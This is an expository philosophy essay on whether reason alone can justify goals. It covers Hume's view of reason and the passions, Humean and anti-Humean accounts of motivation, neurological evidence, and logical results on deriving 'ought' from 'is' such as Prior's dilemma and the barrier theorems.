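# Motivation, Preference and Value in a Rational Agent: Can Reason Alone Justify Goals?

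## Hume's claim and the questions it contains

*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) defines practical reason as the human capacity to settle by reflection what to do. People use it constantly to choose means. Someone who wants to be in Edinburgh by noon, for example, works out that she has to catch the early train. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether reasoning can also show that a person ought to want something she does not want. Many thought it could. Plato thought that in a well-ordered soul the rational part rules the appetites. Samuel Clarke, writing in 1706, held that denying that it is wrong to kill an innocent person is as irrational as denying that three times three is nine. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) attacked this whole tradition, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* presents both views alongside his.

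In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By "passions" he meant emotions, feelings and desires. In his best-known illustration, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. Two less famous examples are probably more useful. Hume thought it no more contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or to prefer a lesser good to one that one admits is greater. Because the claim covers absurd self-sacrifice and imprudence as well as selfishness, it is not a defence of selfishness. Hume did think people could condemn the man who saves his finger, but they would need sentiment to do so because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, reason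 alone cannot distinguish between the two choices.

### Two arguments from the *Treatise*

Hume argued, to begin with, that reasoning cannot start an action. The steps are these:

1. All reasoning either compares ideas, as mathematics does, or draws on experience to establish matters of fact, chiefly causes and effects.
2. Comparing ideas never moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. Without some such want the total is only a number.
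3. Knowing causes and effects never moves anyone by itself either. A person expects pleasure or pain from some object and so feels drawn to it or repelled. Reasoning then traces what would bring the object about, and the feeling spreads to those causes. If he cared about neither the cause nor the effect, the link between them would not interest him.
4. So reasoning alone never produces an action.

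Hume inferred that reason cannot resist a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and if reason could supply that impulse, it could also move the agent when nothing opposed it, which contradicts step 4. Yet people do feel what they call a struggle between reason and desire. Hume thought this was because they mistake calm passions for reason. These passions, such as kindness to children, the love of life and a general appetite for what is good, cause little disturbance. He held that people show strength of mind when their calm passions prevail over violent ones.

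Hume's other argument does not concern causes. He wrote that a passion is "an original existence" and copies nothing. When a man is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Contradiction is a mismatch between an idea and the thing it represents. Since a passion represents nothing, no truth can contradict it. In a later section of the *Treatise*, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume explicitly stated the missing premise, that reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood, and extended the conclusion from passions to volitions and actions. On his view, actions can deserve praise or blame but cannot, strictly speaking, be reasonable or unreasonable.

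Hume allowed that we can loosely call a desire or an action unreasonable when it depends on a mistake. Someone might see a fruit from a distance, wrongly think it is delicious, and choose a hopeless way of reaching it. The desire depends on a mistake about the fruit, and the action on a mistake about the means. In both cases the fault lies in the judgment. Once the person learns that the fruit is foul, the desire stops by itself.

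In *Was Hume a Humean?*, Millgram (1995) grants that both arguments are valid but objects that their premises beg the question. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning will say that it is a third kind of reasoning, which step 1 leaves out. They will also deny that reason only discovers truths, because they think it can also arrive correctly at a new intention. Millgram thinks the premises looked natural to Hume because of his theory of mental content. Hume took ideas to be something like pictures, which represent things by resembling them. A picture can be more or less vivid, and Hume used vividness to distinguish believing in a golden mountain from merely imagining one. But no degree of vividness turns a picture of a golden mountain into a desire for one, so desires had to be something other than representations.

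Hardly anyone now holds that theory, and without it the claim that passions represent nothing looks weak. Anger at a friend's betrayal, for example, seems to be about the betrayal. Modern followers of Hume therefore make the milder claim that a desire aims at a goal, whereas a belief aims at truth, as Cullity and Gaut (1997) explain in the introduction to their collection *Ethics and Practical Reason*.

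### A smoker, and some terms

Much of the argument about Hume depends on words such as "want" and "reason", which people use in several senses. For example, a smoker may reach for a cigarette after dinner even though she would rather not want it and thinks smoking is bad.

Her *motivation* is whatever moves her to act, whether or not she endorses it, and here it is the craving. A *preference* ranks one option or outcome above another, and she prefers an evening free of the craving to the evening she is having. Her opinion that smoking is bad is an *evaluative belief*, a belief about what is good, right or worth having. Preferences and evaluative beliefs can also conflict. Another smoker might agree that the habit is bad but still be fond of it, and prefer life with the craving to life without it.

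She also has *beliefs*, which represent how the world is and should change when the evidence does. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. She might have a credence of 0.9 that there is a packet in the drawer. A *desire*, in the broad sense that philosophers use in this debate, is any state that disposes an agent to bring something about, which includes both her craving and her settled wish to stay healthy. If she values health for its own sake, it is a *terminal value* for her. She values the nicotine gum in her bag only because it helps to bring about something else she values, so it has only *instrumental value*.

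People often fail to act on their own judgment. This failure, called akrasia or weakness of will, does not decide between Hume and his opponents, because both can explain it. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a person who goes on reading a mystery novel for another hour while judging that she should be working on a conference paper. Hume can easily explain her behavior as a stronger passion overcoming a calmer one. His opponents can explain it too, since they claim only that reason makes demands on people, not that people always meet them.

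The noun "reason" also has two senses that need to be distinguished. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which an agent acts. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it, and an honest minister may act for that reason. A corrupt minister introduces the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity is still a normative reason for the tax, but it is not her motivating reason.

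Having a normative reason also differs from having attitudes that fit together. A *coherence requirement* demands that attitudes fit together without saying what any single attitude must be. Suppose a man wants most to be healthy, but out of habit he intends to smoke, sees that he must light up to do so, and lights up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses a similar case to make the point that he achieves a local sort of coherence, since his means match his intention. It may still be false that he ought to light up.

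### Three questions

With these terms in hand, one can separate three questions that discussions of Hume often run together.

- *Can belief alone move an agent?* The Humean theory of motivation answers no: action always requires a desire.
- *Do normative reasons depend on desires?* The Humean theory of reasons answers yes: an agent has a reason to act only if the act serves something she already desires or cares about.
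- *Can anyone deduce a goal from premises that contain no goal?* This is a question of logic, and a close relative of the gap between "is" and "ought".

Even if action always requires a desire, it does not follow that reasons depend on desires. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel accepted the claim about motivation but rejected the claim about reasons, and Cullity and Gaut reconstruct how he did so. A woman who helps a man in pain wants to help him, but she may want to because she has recognised his pain as a reason for helping. In that case, her desire is part of being moved by a reason that was already there.

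The independence holds in the other direction too. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an agent's reasons depend on the motivational states she already has, but his argument does not require all of these states to be desires. One could believe that a conviction about duty motivates some people without the help of a desire, and still think that a person who lacks any such motivation has no reason to do her duty.

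Whether facts can prove what a person ought to do is a separate question from whether the conclusion would motivate her. If someone proved to a smoker from medical facts that she ought to quit, she could accept every step of the proof and still smoke. Hume argued against the rationalists of his day that knowing what virtue is differs from conforming one's will to it, so they also had to show how that knowledge is connected to the will. Conversely, even if no such proof exists, the smoker's belief that smoking is bad might still motivate her, wherever she got it.

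The lack of a proof also would not show that reasons depend on desires. Realists in this debate think that there are facts about reasons independent of anyone's deliberation. They can treat "pain is a reason to relieve it" as a basic truth, not derived from anything else. Humeans about reasons also need a basic premise, which is the Humean theory itself. Without it, "she wants to be healthy" and "quitting would make her healthy" imply nothing about what she has reason to do.

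Most writers on the subject accept that a normative reason must be able to move an agent who is fully rational and well informed. Cullity and Gaut point out that this principle, even combined with the claim that all motivation requires desire, makes reasons depend on people's existing desires only if what an agent would desire after ideal deliberation depends on what she desires now. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, made a more general objection. She argued that doubts about whether reason can motivate always presuppose a doubt about whether reason gives any guidance on what to do. If reason does require certain ends, then a rational agent can be moved by the requirement, and people who stay unmoved are less than fully rational. If she is right, observations about human motivation cannot by themselves settle what reason requires.

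Humeans hold that an agent has reason to do only what serves something she already desires or cares about. Rationalists hold that reason alone can require an agent to have some ends, whatever she now wants. Sceptics about all practical reason hold that no desire, intention or action is rational or irrational, even when someone ignores the obvious means to her own end.

### Was Hume a Humean?

Hume may belong with the sceptics, though he is usually read as an instrumentalist, someone who thinks that working out means to ends is the only kind of practical reasoning, but that it does bind people. Millgram argues that Hume's arguments, if they work at all, also apply to reasoning about means. Suppose I want a persimmon, know that there is one on top of the refrigerator, have no competing desire, and still form no intention to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call this irrational, but Hume,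 as Millgram reads him, would call it only unusual. People's desires do tend to follow their beliefs about means, but on this reading that is only a fact about human psychology.

Defenders of the usual, instrumentalist reading point to the words "reason alone", which seem to leave room for practical reasoning that starts from a desire. Millgram replies that nearly all reasoning needs premises, so needing a desire as a premise would not set practical reasoning apart. He takes Hume to mean that passion must add something after the reasoning is over. He concedes that an appendix to Hume's later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* sounds instrumentalist, perhaps because Hume had by then changed his mind about vividness. *Hume and practical reason* rejects the sceptical reading altogether. It traces that reading to Kantian assumptions about what practical reason must be, and argues that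 for Hume, people reason practically when they articulate and evaluate traits of character together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that on both the instrumentalist and sceptical readings, Hume denies that reason can evaluate ends.

Hume's account gives no ground for calling people irrational when they fail to take the means to their ends, as long as they hold no false belief. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the open window is his only escape, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. The man has no false belief, yet he is plainly irrational. Largely because of cases like this, modern Humeans keep the requirement to take the means to one's ends and drop Hume's wider scepticism. *What's Special About Humeanism* (Hubin, 1999) therefore calls their theories descendants of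 Hume's rather than his own.

They then have to explain why this one requirement holds when no requirement on ends does. In the collection that Cullity and Gaut edited, James Dreier argued that following the instrumental requirement is a condition of having practical reasons at all. Nobody could give a reason to a person who refused to take the means to her ends. Giving her a further desire to be instrumentally rational would not help, because she would fail to act on that one too. Dreier concluded that no other requirement has this standing, and that reasons independent of desire probably do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the last step, because even if nobody can have reasons without being disposed to take the means to her ends, this does not show what those reasons are or whether all of them come from her desires.

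## How belief and desire produce action

The belief–desire model of action retains Hume's claim that belief alone never moves anyone to act. In the simplest case, a woman wants a coffee, believes that she can get one by walking to the café, and walks there. Her desire gives her a goal, and her belief connects that goal to something she can do. Often the desire itself comes from another desire and a belief. She may want the coffee only because she wants to stay alert and believes that coffee will help.

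The desire and the belief also have to cause the action. In *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Holton (2009) attributes this point to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. The woman might want a coffee and know that the café sells it, but go in only to get out of the rain. In that case, her desire for coffee does not explain why she went in.

People have many desires at once, so the model also needs an account of how they compete. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) proposes that a person's motivation to do something increases with the strength of her desire and with her confidence that the act will satisfy it. She then tries to do whatever she is most motivated to do. She could therefore want to see a friend more than she wants a coffee and still go to the café, because she thinks the friend is probably out.

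### Smith's argument from direction of fit

None of this yet shows that a belief could not motivate action without a desire. The best-known argument that it could not is in Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). It relies on a difference between beliefs and desires called *direction of fit*, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In her example, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they should fit the world, while desires are like the shopping list because a mismatch is grounds for changing the world rather than the desire.

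Smith's argument runs as follows:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

Jonathan Dancy and others object to step 1 because Smith uses "motivating reason" to mean the psychological state that explains an action, not the consideration the agent acts on. A man who helps a neighbour in need is thinking about the neighbour's need, not about his own desire to help. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that such considerations motivate people in a sense, but argues that they do so only because of background desires and beliefs. He adds that some agents cannot deliberate at all, and only their psychological states can explain what they do. This seems a good answer,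 because a man who noticed the neighbour's need but did not care about it would not have been moved by it. The disagreement is then about what caring consists in.

Step 2 depends on what "must fit" means. Smith first explained it in terms of what beliefs and desires tend to do. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, quotes his claim that a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, while a desire that it be so tends to last and disposes her to bring it about. This generalisation is shaky, because some people cling to beliefs against plain evidence, and others stop wanting a thing once they see they cannot have it. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) therefore explains the difference in normative terms, by what should happen. Smith (1988) had already used such terms in *Reason and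 Desire*, where he described a mismatch as a "ground" for changing the belief.

The normative version of direction of fit accounts well for stubborn believers, but it weakens Smith's argument elsewhere. If a belief is at fault when it is false, that explains when a person should give it up, but not what it can cause while she has it. Smith needs direction of fit to explain both, and it is not clear that any single version of the idea can.

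Most of the dispute concerns step 3. Some philosophers think that a moral judgment is both a belief and a desire, a single state which critics have nicknamed a "besire". Smith called such a state incoherent because, when someone perceived that its content was false, it would have to disappear as a belief and persist as a desire. Holton and Bromwich both reply that the belief and the desire would have different contents. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not to make it the case that racism is wrong. Her state could dispose her to fight racism and still disappear if she found good reason to think that racism is not wrong, so the charge of incoherence fails.

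Smith's second objection is that if belief and desire were a single state, nobody could keep one and lose the other, yet people with depression seem to go on believing that they ought to do something after losing all motivation to do it. Bromwich answers that Smith merely assumes the belief survives. She cites clinical research on depressed people's irrational thoughts and their unduly negative view of themselves, their surroundings and their future, so perhaps their moral beliefs change too. But taking a bleak view of the future is different from ceasing to believe that one ought to call a sick friend. Many depressed people feel guilty about such failures, which suggests that they still believe they ought to act.

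Bromwich holds that all beliefs, moral or not, dispose people to act. She imagines a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head, though she has no wish to deceive him, and she is not surprised to read later that the turtles are safe. It is hard to see how she believes they are endangered. The example shows that beliefs come with dispositions, but a Humean can reply that nodding would also take some wish to answer truthfully. If Margot wanted to mislead her colleague, she would shake her head while still believing the turtles were endangered.

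Another objection is that step 3 is true only because Smith has stretched the word "desire". For the purposes of the argument, he counted hopes and wishes as desires, or "pro-attitudes". If anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action involves one, and the Humean theory of motivation is trivial. Holton doubts that Smith meant this, since Smith argued against besires when he could simply have called them desires. But if Smith meant something narrower, desires must have some distinguishing features, and some actions may not involve any state with those features. Intentions, for example, may lead to action without being desires, because people can control what they intend in a way that they cannot control what they want. Holton also mentions a man who compulsively switches on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it, and many people would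 hesitate to say that he wants the radios on.

### Sinhababu's stronger theory

Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that a desire is present when someone acts, not where it came from. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same journal later that year, criticized Smith for not bringing out the central issue between the two sides. Smith himself thinks that a belief can produce a desire. On his view, a rational person who judges that she would want something if she were fully rational will come to want it.

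Sinhababu thinks that this gives away too much, and his version of the Humean theory has two parts:

- Action requires a desire, and it requires no mental states other than a desire and a means-end belief.
- Reasoning can change a person's desires only if it has a desire among its premises.

Sinhababu calls the second part "Desire Out? Desire In!". In *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008), he explained why a Humean needs it. If beliefs could create desires by reasoning alone, reason could produce many new desires to oppose the old ones, and would hardly be a slave to desire. He defends both parts as truths about human psychology, not as necessary truths, and allows that other kinds of agents might work differently.

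To avoid the charge of triviality, Sinhababu describes desire in enough detail that the theory could turn out to be false. Desires move people to act, but they also affect feeling and attention. A person feels pleasure when something she wants becomes more likely, or when she vividly imagines it, and displeasure when it becomes less likely. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table. Vivid images of what someone wants make the desire stronger. Desires also come in two kinds that feel different. *Positive desires* bring delight when things go well and disappointment when they do not, whereas *aversions* bring relief or anxiety.

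Sinhababu applies this account to duty, where the Humean theory looks weakest. People often say they are doing something because they have to, not because they want to, and the American philosopher John Searle used this contrast against Davidson and Humeans generally. Sinhababu gives the example of a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers in the morning. As the teacher sits down to grade them, friends invite him to a party.

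In one version, the teacher is tempted because the party excites him and grading looks dreary, but he dreads facing his students with nothing to hand back. Sinhababu explains this as a conflict between a positive desire for the party and an aversion to breaking the promise. When people say they do not "want" to do their duty, they mean only that they have no positive desire to do it.

In the other version, the teacher never considers leaving the papers. He is somewhat disappointed about missing the party, but grading seems necessary to him, and he acts on the calmer of his two motives. Sinhababu attributes this calm to a lack of vivid images, since obligation is an abstract idea and a reliable man does not spend time picturing himself failing his students. Other strong desires can be calm too. If someone offered Sinhababu's family $100 for him to jump from a fourth-storey window, he would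 refuse without much feeling. If a billionaire offered $100 million to Doctors Without Borders on the same terms, he would have to think about it, and his aversion to dying would become violent once he imagined the fall. People can also feel they have no choice when no duty is involved. A traveller with an expensive plane ticket for Thursday feels that she cannot go to a party on Friday, however much she would like to.

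An opponent could explain the tempted teacher just as well with a desire for the party and a belief that breaking promises is wrong. Sinhababu answers that his explanation is simpler. A man surrounded by bees gets up and moves, and he feels anxiety rather than disappointment. No moral belief is involved, so everybody has to accept that aversions exist and move people. The Humean then explains duty with aversions alone, while the opponent adds a source of motivation that no other case requires.

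### Desires that come from beliefs

Smith's conclusion is compatible with the main rival to Humeanism. Nagel accepted that action always requires a desire. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he distinguished desires that simply come over people, such as hunger, from *motivated desires*, which people arrive at by decision and after deliberation. Both sides accept that some motivated desires come from other desires, as when someone with a headache comes to want a painkiller. Nagel claimed that others come from beliefs. On his view, such a desire still helps to produce the action, but a belief explains why the person has it.

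The most discussed example is Stephen Darwall's. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who suffer from brown lung and low wages, and whose employers have used violence to keep out unions. Shocked and dismayed, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that her awareness of the workers' suffering produced her desire to help, and that this desire did not depend on an earlier one.

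Sinhababu takes Roberta's shock as evidence against this. People feel dismay when the world turns out worse than they wanted, so she probably had an aversion to suffering before she saw the film. Darwall objects that someone with such a desire would have thought about suffering before. But a desire can lie dormant for a long time. Sinhababu strongly wants his mother not to come to harm, but he rarely thinks about it because he knows she is careful and lives in a safe place. He also imagines a viewer, Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and has a sadistic streak. Pinkerton learns everything that Roberta learns from the film, then looks for a job with the company's anti-union thugs.

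The example of Pinkerton shows that the film's facts do not move everyone in the same way, but he may also differ from Roberta in what he believes about right and wrong. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, therefore changes the example so that Roberta comes to believe she has a moral obligation to help, and this belief causes her to help. Humeans then have to suppose that she already had something like a desire to do whatever is right. May thinks the burden of proof is on them, because people constantly explain actions by citing such beliefs alone. His Google search returned over 35 million results for phrases like "because it was the right thing to do", against 4.5 million for phrases like "because he wanted to do the right thing".

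These counts are weak evidence because speakers leave out desires they expect everyone to take for granted. When people say they took an umbrella because it was raining, nobody concludes that they had no desire to stay dry. May knows that Humeans can treat such explanations as abbreviations, but he thinks they need an independent argument for doing so.

One such argument is that the Humean theory is simpler, and May has a reasonable reply. Psychologists ended up distinguishing several kinds of memory, so there is no strong presumption that the mind is simple. May's rationalism also adds only a transition from a belief to a desire, not a new kind of mental state, and Humeans already accept such transitions when another desire is present.

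The philosopher James Lenman granted that a belief might cause a desire directly, but argued that it could not make the desire intelligible. Nagel imagined someone who wants to put parsley on the moon because he believes there is none there. Lenman held that a desire that came from a moral belief alone would be just as baffling. May replies that the cases differ, because the belief that an act is right shows what the person saw in doing it, and the belief about parsley does not.

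Humeans can still ask why the belief leads to a desire in some people and not in others. May answers that some people are disposed to make the transition. This disposition is different from a desire to do what is right. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, will normally conclude that the match is off. To do so, she needs a disposition to reason in that way, but not a third belief that she should draw the conclusion. Similarly, a disposition to want what one believes is right could produce a new desire without being a goal which that desire serves.

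Smith accepts much of Nagel's view and objects mainly to how Nagel describes it. Someone's beliefs about the rain and a match may explain why she concludes that the match is off, but nobody would call them her *motives* for believing it. In the same way, a moral belief might rationally explain a desire without motivating it, because a motive has to contain a goal and a belief contains none. Smith insists that this is more than a point about words. Humeans do lose one argument, since on his account the fact that beliefs cannot be motives is no evidence that they cannot give rise to desires.

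Other philosophers give belief a more direct role. T. M. Scanlon holds that what moves people is seeing something as a reason, even when they act on a desire. His example is having to tell a friend unwelcome news, which one may have no desire to do. Friedrich (2013) argues in *Belief and Motivation* that rationality requires a person to be motivated to do what she believes she has most reason to do. He adds that she can become motivated because of that belief, by exercising her capacity for rational agency.

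Sinhababu explains Scanlon's example with two aversions, one to upsetting the friend and a stronger one to leaving him uninformed. A Humean can also accept the first half of Friedrich's argument. It states a coherence requirement, which a person could satisfy by having a standing desire to do whatever she has most reason to do. Only the second half conflicts with Humeanism, and to defend it Friedrich has to show that the capacity for rational agency does not include such a desire.

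The American philosopher Michael Huemer argues against Hume in *Moral Motivation*, an essay based on his book *Ethical Intuitionism*. He lists four kinds of motive: appetites, emotions, prudence, and impartial judgments about what is good or right. If "desire" covers all four, the Humean theory is trivial. If it covers only appetites and emotions, as he thinks it ordinarily does, the theory is false, because people sometimes refrain from what they want to do because they judge it unwise or unjust. He thinks Humeans are misled by their choice of examples. The belief that the airport train is about to leave favours neither getting on it nor staying off, but the belief that it would be good to go to the airport favours getting on.

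Sinhababu's account of desire avoids this dilemma. It is broader than appetite and emotion, since it includes calm aversions to acting unwisely or unjustly, but it is narrow enough that it could turn out to be false. Huemer is right that evaluative beliefs single out a course of action, but the dispute is over whether they also move anyone to take it. Plenty of people believe it would be good to go to the gym but stay at home. Huemer also argues that judgments and desires differ in kind, so their strengths cannot be compared. If he is right, it is hard to explain why people who judge that they should not eat cake usually resist a mild appetite but often give in to real hunger.

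### Evidence from brain damage and from addiction

Some philosophers have looked to neurology for evidence, mostly to challenge *internalism*, the view that moral judgments motivate by themselves. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, drew on clinical work with people who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients usually keep their intelligence but repeatedly make bad decisions. The best-known patient, EVR, performed normally on tests of social and moral reasoning while his career and marriage failed. The patients also lacked the usual change in skin conductance when they saw emotionally charged pictures, which Roskies took as a sign of missing motivation. She concluded that they had normal moral beliefs but no inclination to act on them, which made them "walking counterexamples" to internalism.

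Michael Cholbi replied that the patients do not have moral beliefs. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that even Cholbi cannot explain their behaviour without attributing such beliefs to them. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine made the more damaging objection that the tests asked patients about hypothetical situations, whereas internalism concerns what a person judges that she herself should do here and now. Somebody could do well on the tests but seldom make judgments about what to do herself. The patients' judgment may not be normal even in hypothetical cases, because people with damage to both sides of this region judge failed attempts to harm others, including attempted murder, more leniently than healthy people do.

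Even if Roskies is right, her patients would refute the view that moral belief always motivates, but not Nagel's or May's view, since neither says that it motivates everyone. A Humean would say that the injury removed a desire to act well, while a rationalist would say that it removed the disposition to form such desires in response to moral beliefs. On either explanation, we would expect the patient to judge correctly but not act on the judgment.

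Research on addiction bears on what a desire is. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting", the pull that a reward has on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. In one set of experiments, they destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' reward systems. The rats stopped eating on their own and would have starved, but when they tasted sugar they made the same facial movements of enjoyment as healthy rats. People with an addiction, by contrast, can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before.

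These findings count against the view that people always act for the sake of pleasure. They are also some evidence against Sinhababu's claim that a desire brings pleasure in proportion to its strength. But his claim is about the pleasure of imagining or expecting something, and an addict may well feel a thrill at the prospect of a drug he no longer enjoys taking. The experiments do not test whether a moral belief could produce wanting.

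May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, makes a similar point about research on how the brain realises desires, including studies of Tourette's syndrome. At most, this research shows that a desire precedes normal action, which many opponents of Hume accept. More useful evidence would show whether a desire always precedes the normative belief as well. Researchers could, for example, follow people who change their minds about a moral question and look for signs of the relevant desire beforehand. But if they found none, Sinhababu could say that the desire was dormant, like his concern for his mother's safety. To test his theory, they would need a way to detect a desire that nothing has yet activated.

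## Whether logic can take an agent from facts to goals

Whatever moves people to act, someone might still hope to prove from the facts alone what they should aim at. Suppose everyone in a café queue wants coffee, and Anna is in the queue. It follows that Anna wants coffee, but this only describes a goal she already has. To give her a goal, an argument would have to conclude that she should pursue something. Philosophers usually express such conclusions with "ought", so they have mostly asked whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

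The question goes back to a paragraph in Hume's *Treatise*. Hume complained that every moralist he had read began with the existence of God or remarks about human affairs, then suddenly put an "ought" or "ought not" into every sentence. He wanted them to explain "what seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others". The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, thinks Hume was ruling out the last way his opponents could prove moral claims. Hume had just argued that no substantive moral claim is self-evident, but such claims might still be provable if they followed from self-evident truths of some other kind, as Locke had thought possible.

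An argument is valid by logic alone if its structure guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, whatever the non-logical words mean. By this standard, "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid. Pigden compares it with "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers", which has the same structure, a true premise and a false conclusion. The argument about Fritz needs the further premise that no bachelor has a wife to be logically valid. Pigden calls such a premise, which is true by definition, an analytic *bridge principle*. He uses *logical autonomy* for the claim that logic alone never leads from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion, and *semantic autonomy* for the claim that logic and definitions together never do so. He thinks Hume asserted only logical autonomy.

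### Prior's dilemma

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed that even logical autonomy, as people usually state it, is false. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, presents Prior's case as two arguments:

- Tea is a common drink in England. So either tea is a common drink in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Tea is not a common drink in England. Either tea is a common drink in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

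Both arguments are valid, and both contain the same either-or sentence. If that sentence is moral, the shorter argument derives a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it is not moral, the longer argument derives a plainly moral conclusion from premises that are not moral. Either way, one of the arguments derives an "ought" from an "is".

A few logicians reject the rule that the longer argument uses, which lets us infer one alternative by ruling out the other. The logician Lloyd Humberstone shows in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024) that rejecting the rule does not save Hume's thesis if the denial of a non-moral sentence is always non-moral too. Suppose the either-or sentence is non-moral. Then its denial is also non-moral, and that denial implies that it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. To protect Hume's thesis, we have to call this conclusion non-moral, and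 so its denial as well. But the denial of this conclusion implies that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a moral claim.

Nobody could use Prior's arguments to find out what to do, though. One has the premise that tea-drinking is common in England and the other has the premise that it is not, so they cannot both have true premises. The philosopher Toomas Karmo built a version of Hume's thesis on this. He counts a sentence as moral only if, given the actual facts, its truth depends on which ethical standards are correct. Because tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or sentence is true whatever the standards are, so it counts as non-moral, though it would count as moral in a world without tea. Under this definition, some valid arguments still have non-moral premises and a moral conclusion, but none of them has premises that are all true.

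The drawback is that whether a sentence counts as moral depends on how much tea the English drink. The philosopher Gillian Russell objects that it should depend only on what the sentence means.

### Idle "oughts"

Pigden's own repair, from 1989, starts from the old idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in the premises. Prior's shorter argument is a counterexample, because its conclusion mentions the shooting of New Zealanders and its premise does not. But the fact about tea equally implies that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Almost any claim could replace the one about New Zealanders, and the argument would stay valid.

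Pigden calls such replaceable expressions *vacuous*. He proved that if a non-logical expression appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, it is vacuous. The "ought" in the conclusion of Prior's longer argument is not vacuous, but it already appears in a premise. So one can derive an "ought" from facts about tea, but only a vacuous one. The proof does not rely on anything special about morality, and it also rules out deriving a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them.

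The proof assumes that "ought" is not a logical word, but many logicians treat it as one, like "necessarily", and study its laws in deontic logic. Gerhard Schurz proved a version of Hume's thesis for such logics in the 1990s, in which whatever falls under the "ought" is idle. As Pigden explains it, if some facts imply a conclusion that contains "we ought to smite the godless", they also imply the same conclusion with "the godly" in place of "the godless". Such an "ought" cannot direct anyone to do one thing rather than another.

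Schurz's theorem also requires that the logic contain no law in which the same sentence letter appears both inside and outside an "ought". Many philosophers accept such a law, "ought implies can". In 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that if it is a law, then "Jones cannot pay" implies "It is not the case that Jones ought to pay", which looks like another step from a fact to a norm.

### What the barrier theorems prove

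Other theses share this problem with Hume's. It also seems impossible to derive a claim about everything from claims about particular things, or a claim about the future from claims about the past. In *Barriers to Consequence*, Restall and Russell (2010) noticed that one can construct counterexamples like Prior's against these theses too, and proposed a single treatment for all of them. Russell has since revised that treatment in an article and a 2023 book, *Barriers to Entailment*.

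Russell's version, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, uses models that contain a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. Some of the worlds are "superb", meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. At least one world must be superb, and "it ought to be that *p*" is true if *p* is true in all the superb worlds. What Russell calls an *S-shift* changes which worlds count as superb but leaves the worlds themselves as they are. An S-shift can change whether all New Zealanders ought to be shot, but not whether tea-drinking is common in England.

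In 2010, Restall and Russell counted a sentence as normative only if, in every model where it is true, some S-shift would make it false. By this definition, Prior's either-or sentence is neither normative nor descriptive, because no S-shift can make it false while tea-drinking is common. Critics thought the definition left out too much. Vranas (2010) also argued in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* that Hume's thesis is false, because "A is necessary" implies "A is obligatory".

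Russell now counts a sentence as normative if there is at least one model in which it is true and an S-shift would make it false. All other sentences are descriptive. She applies the same test to a set of premises taken together, and proves this theorem:

*If a set of premises is descriptive and a conclusion is normative, the premises do not imply the conclusion, unless the conclusion is true in every S-shift of every model of the premises.*

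If the exception does not apply, some model makes the premises true and some S-shift of that model makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the shift. The shifted model therefore makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid.

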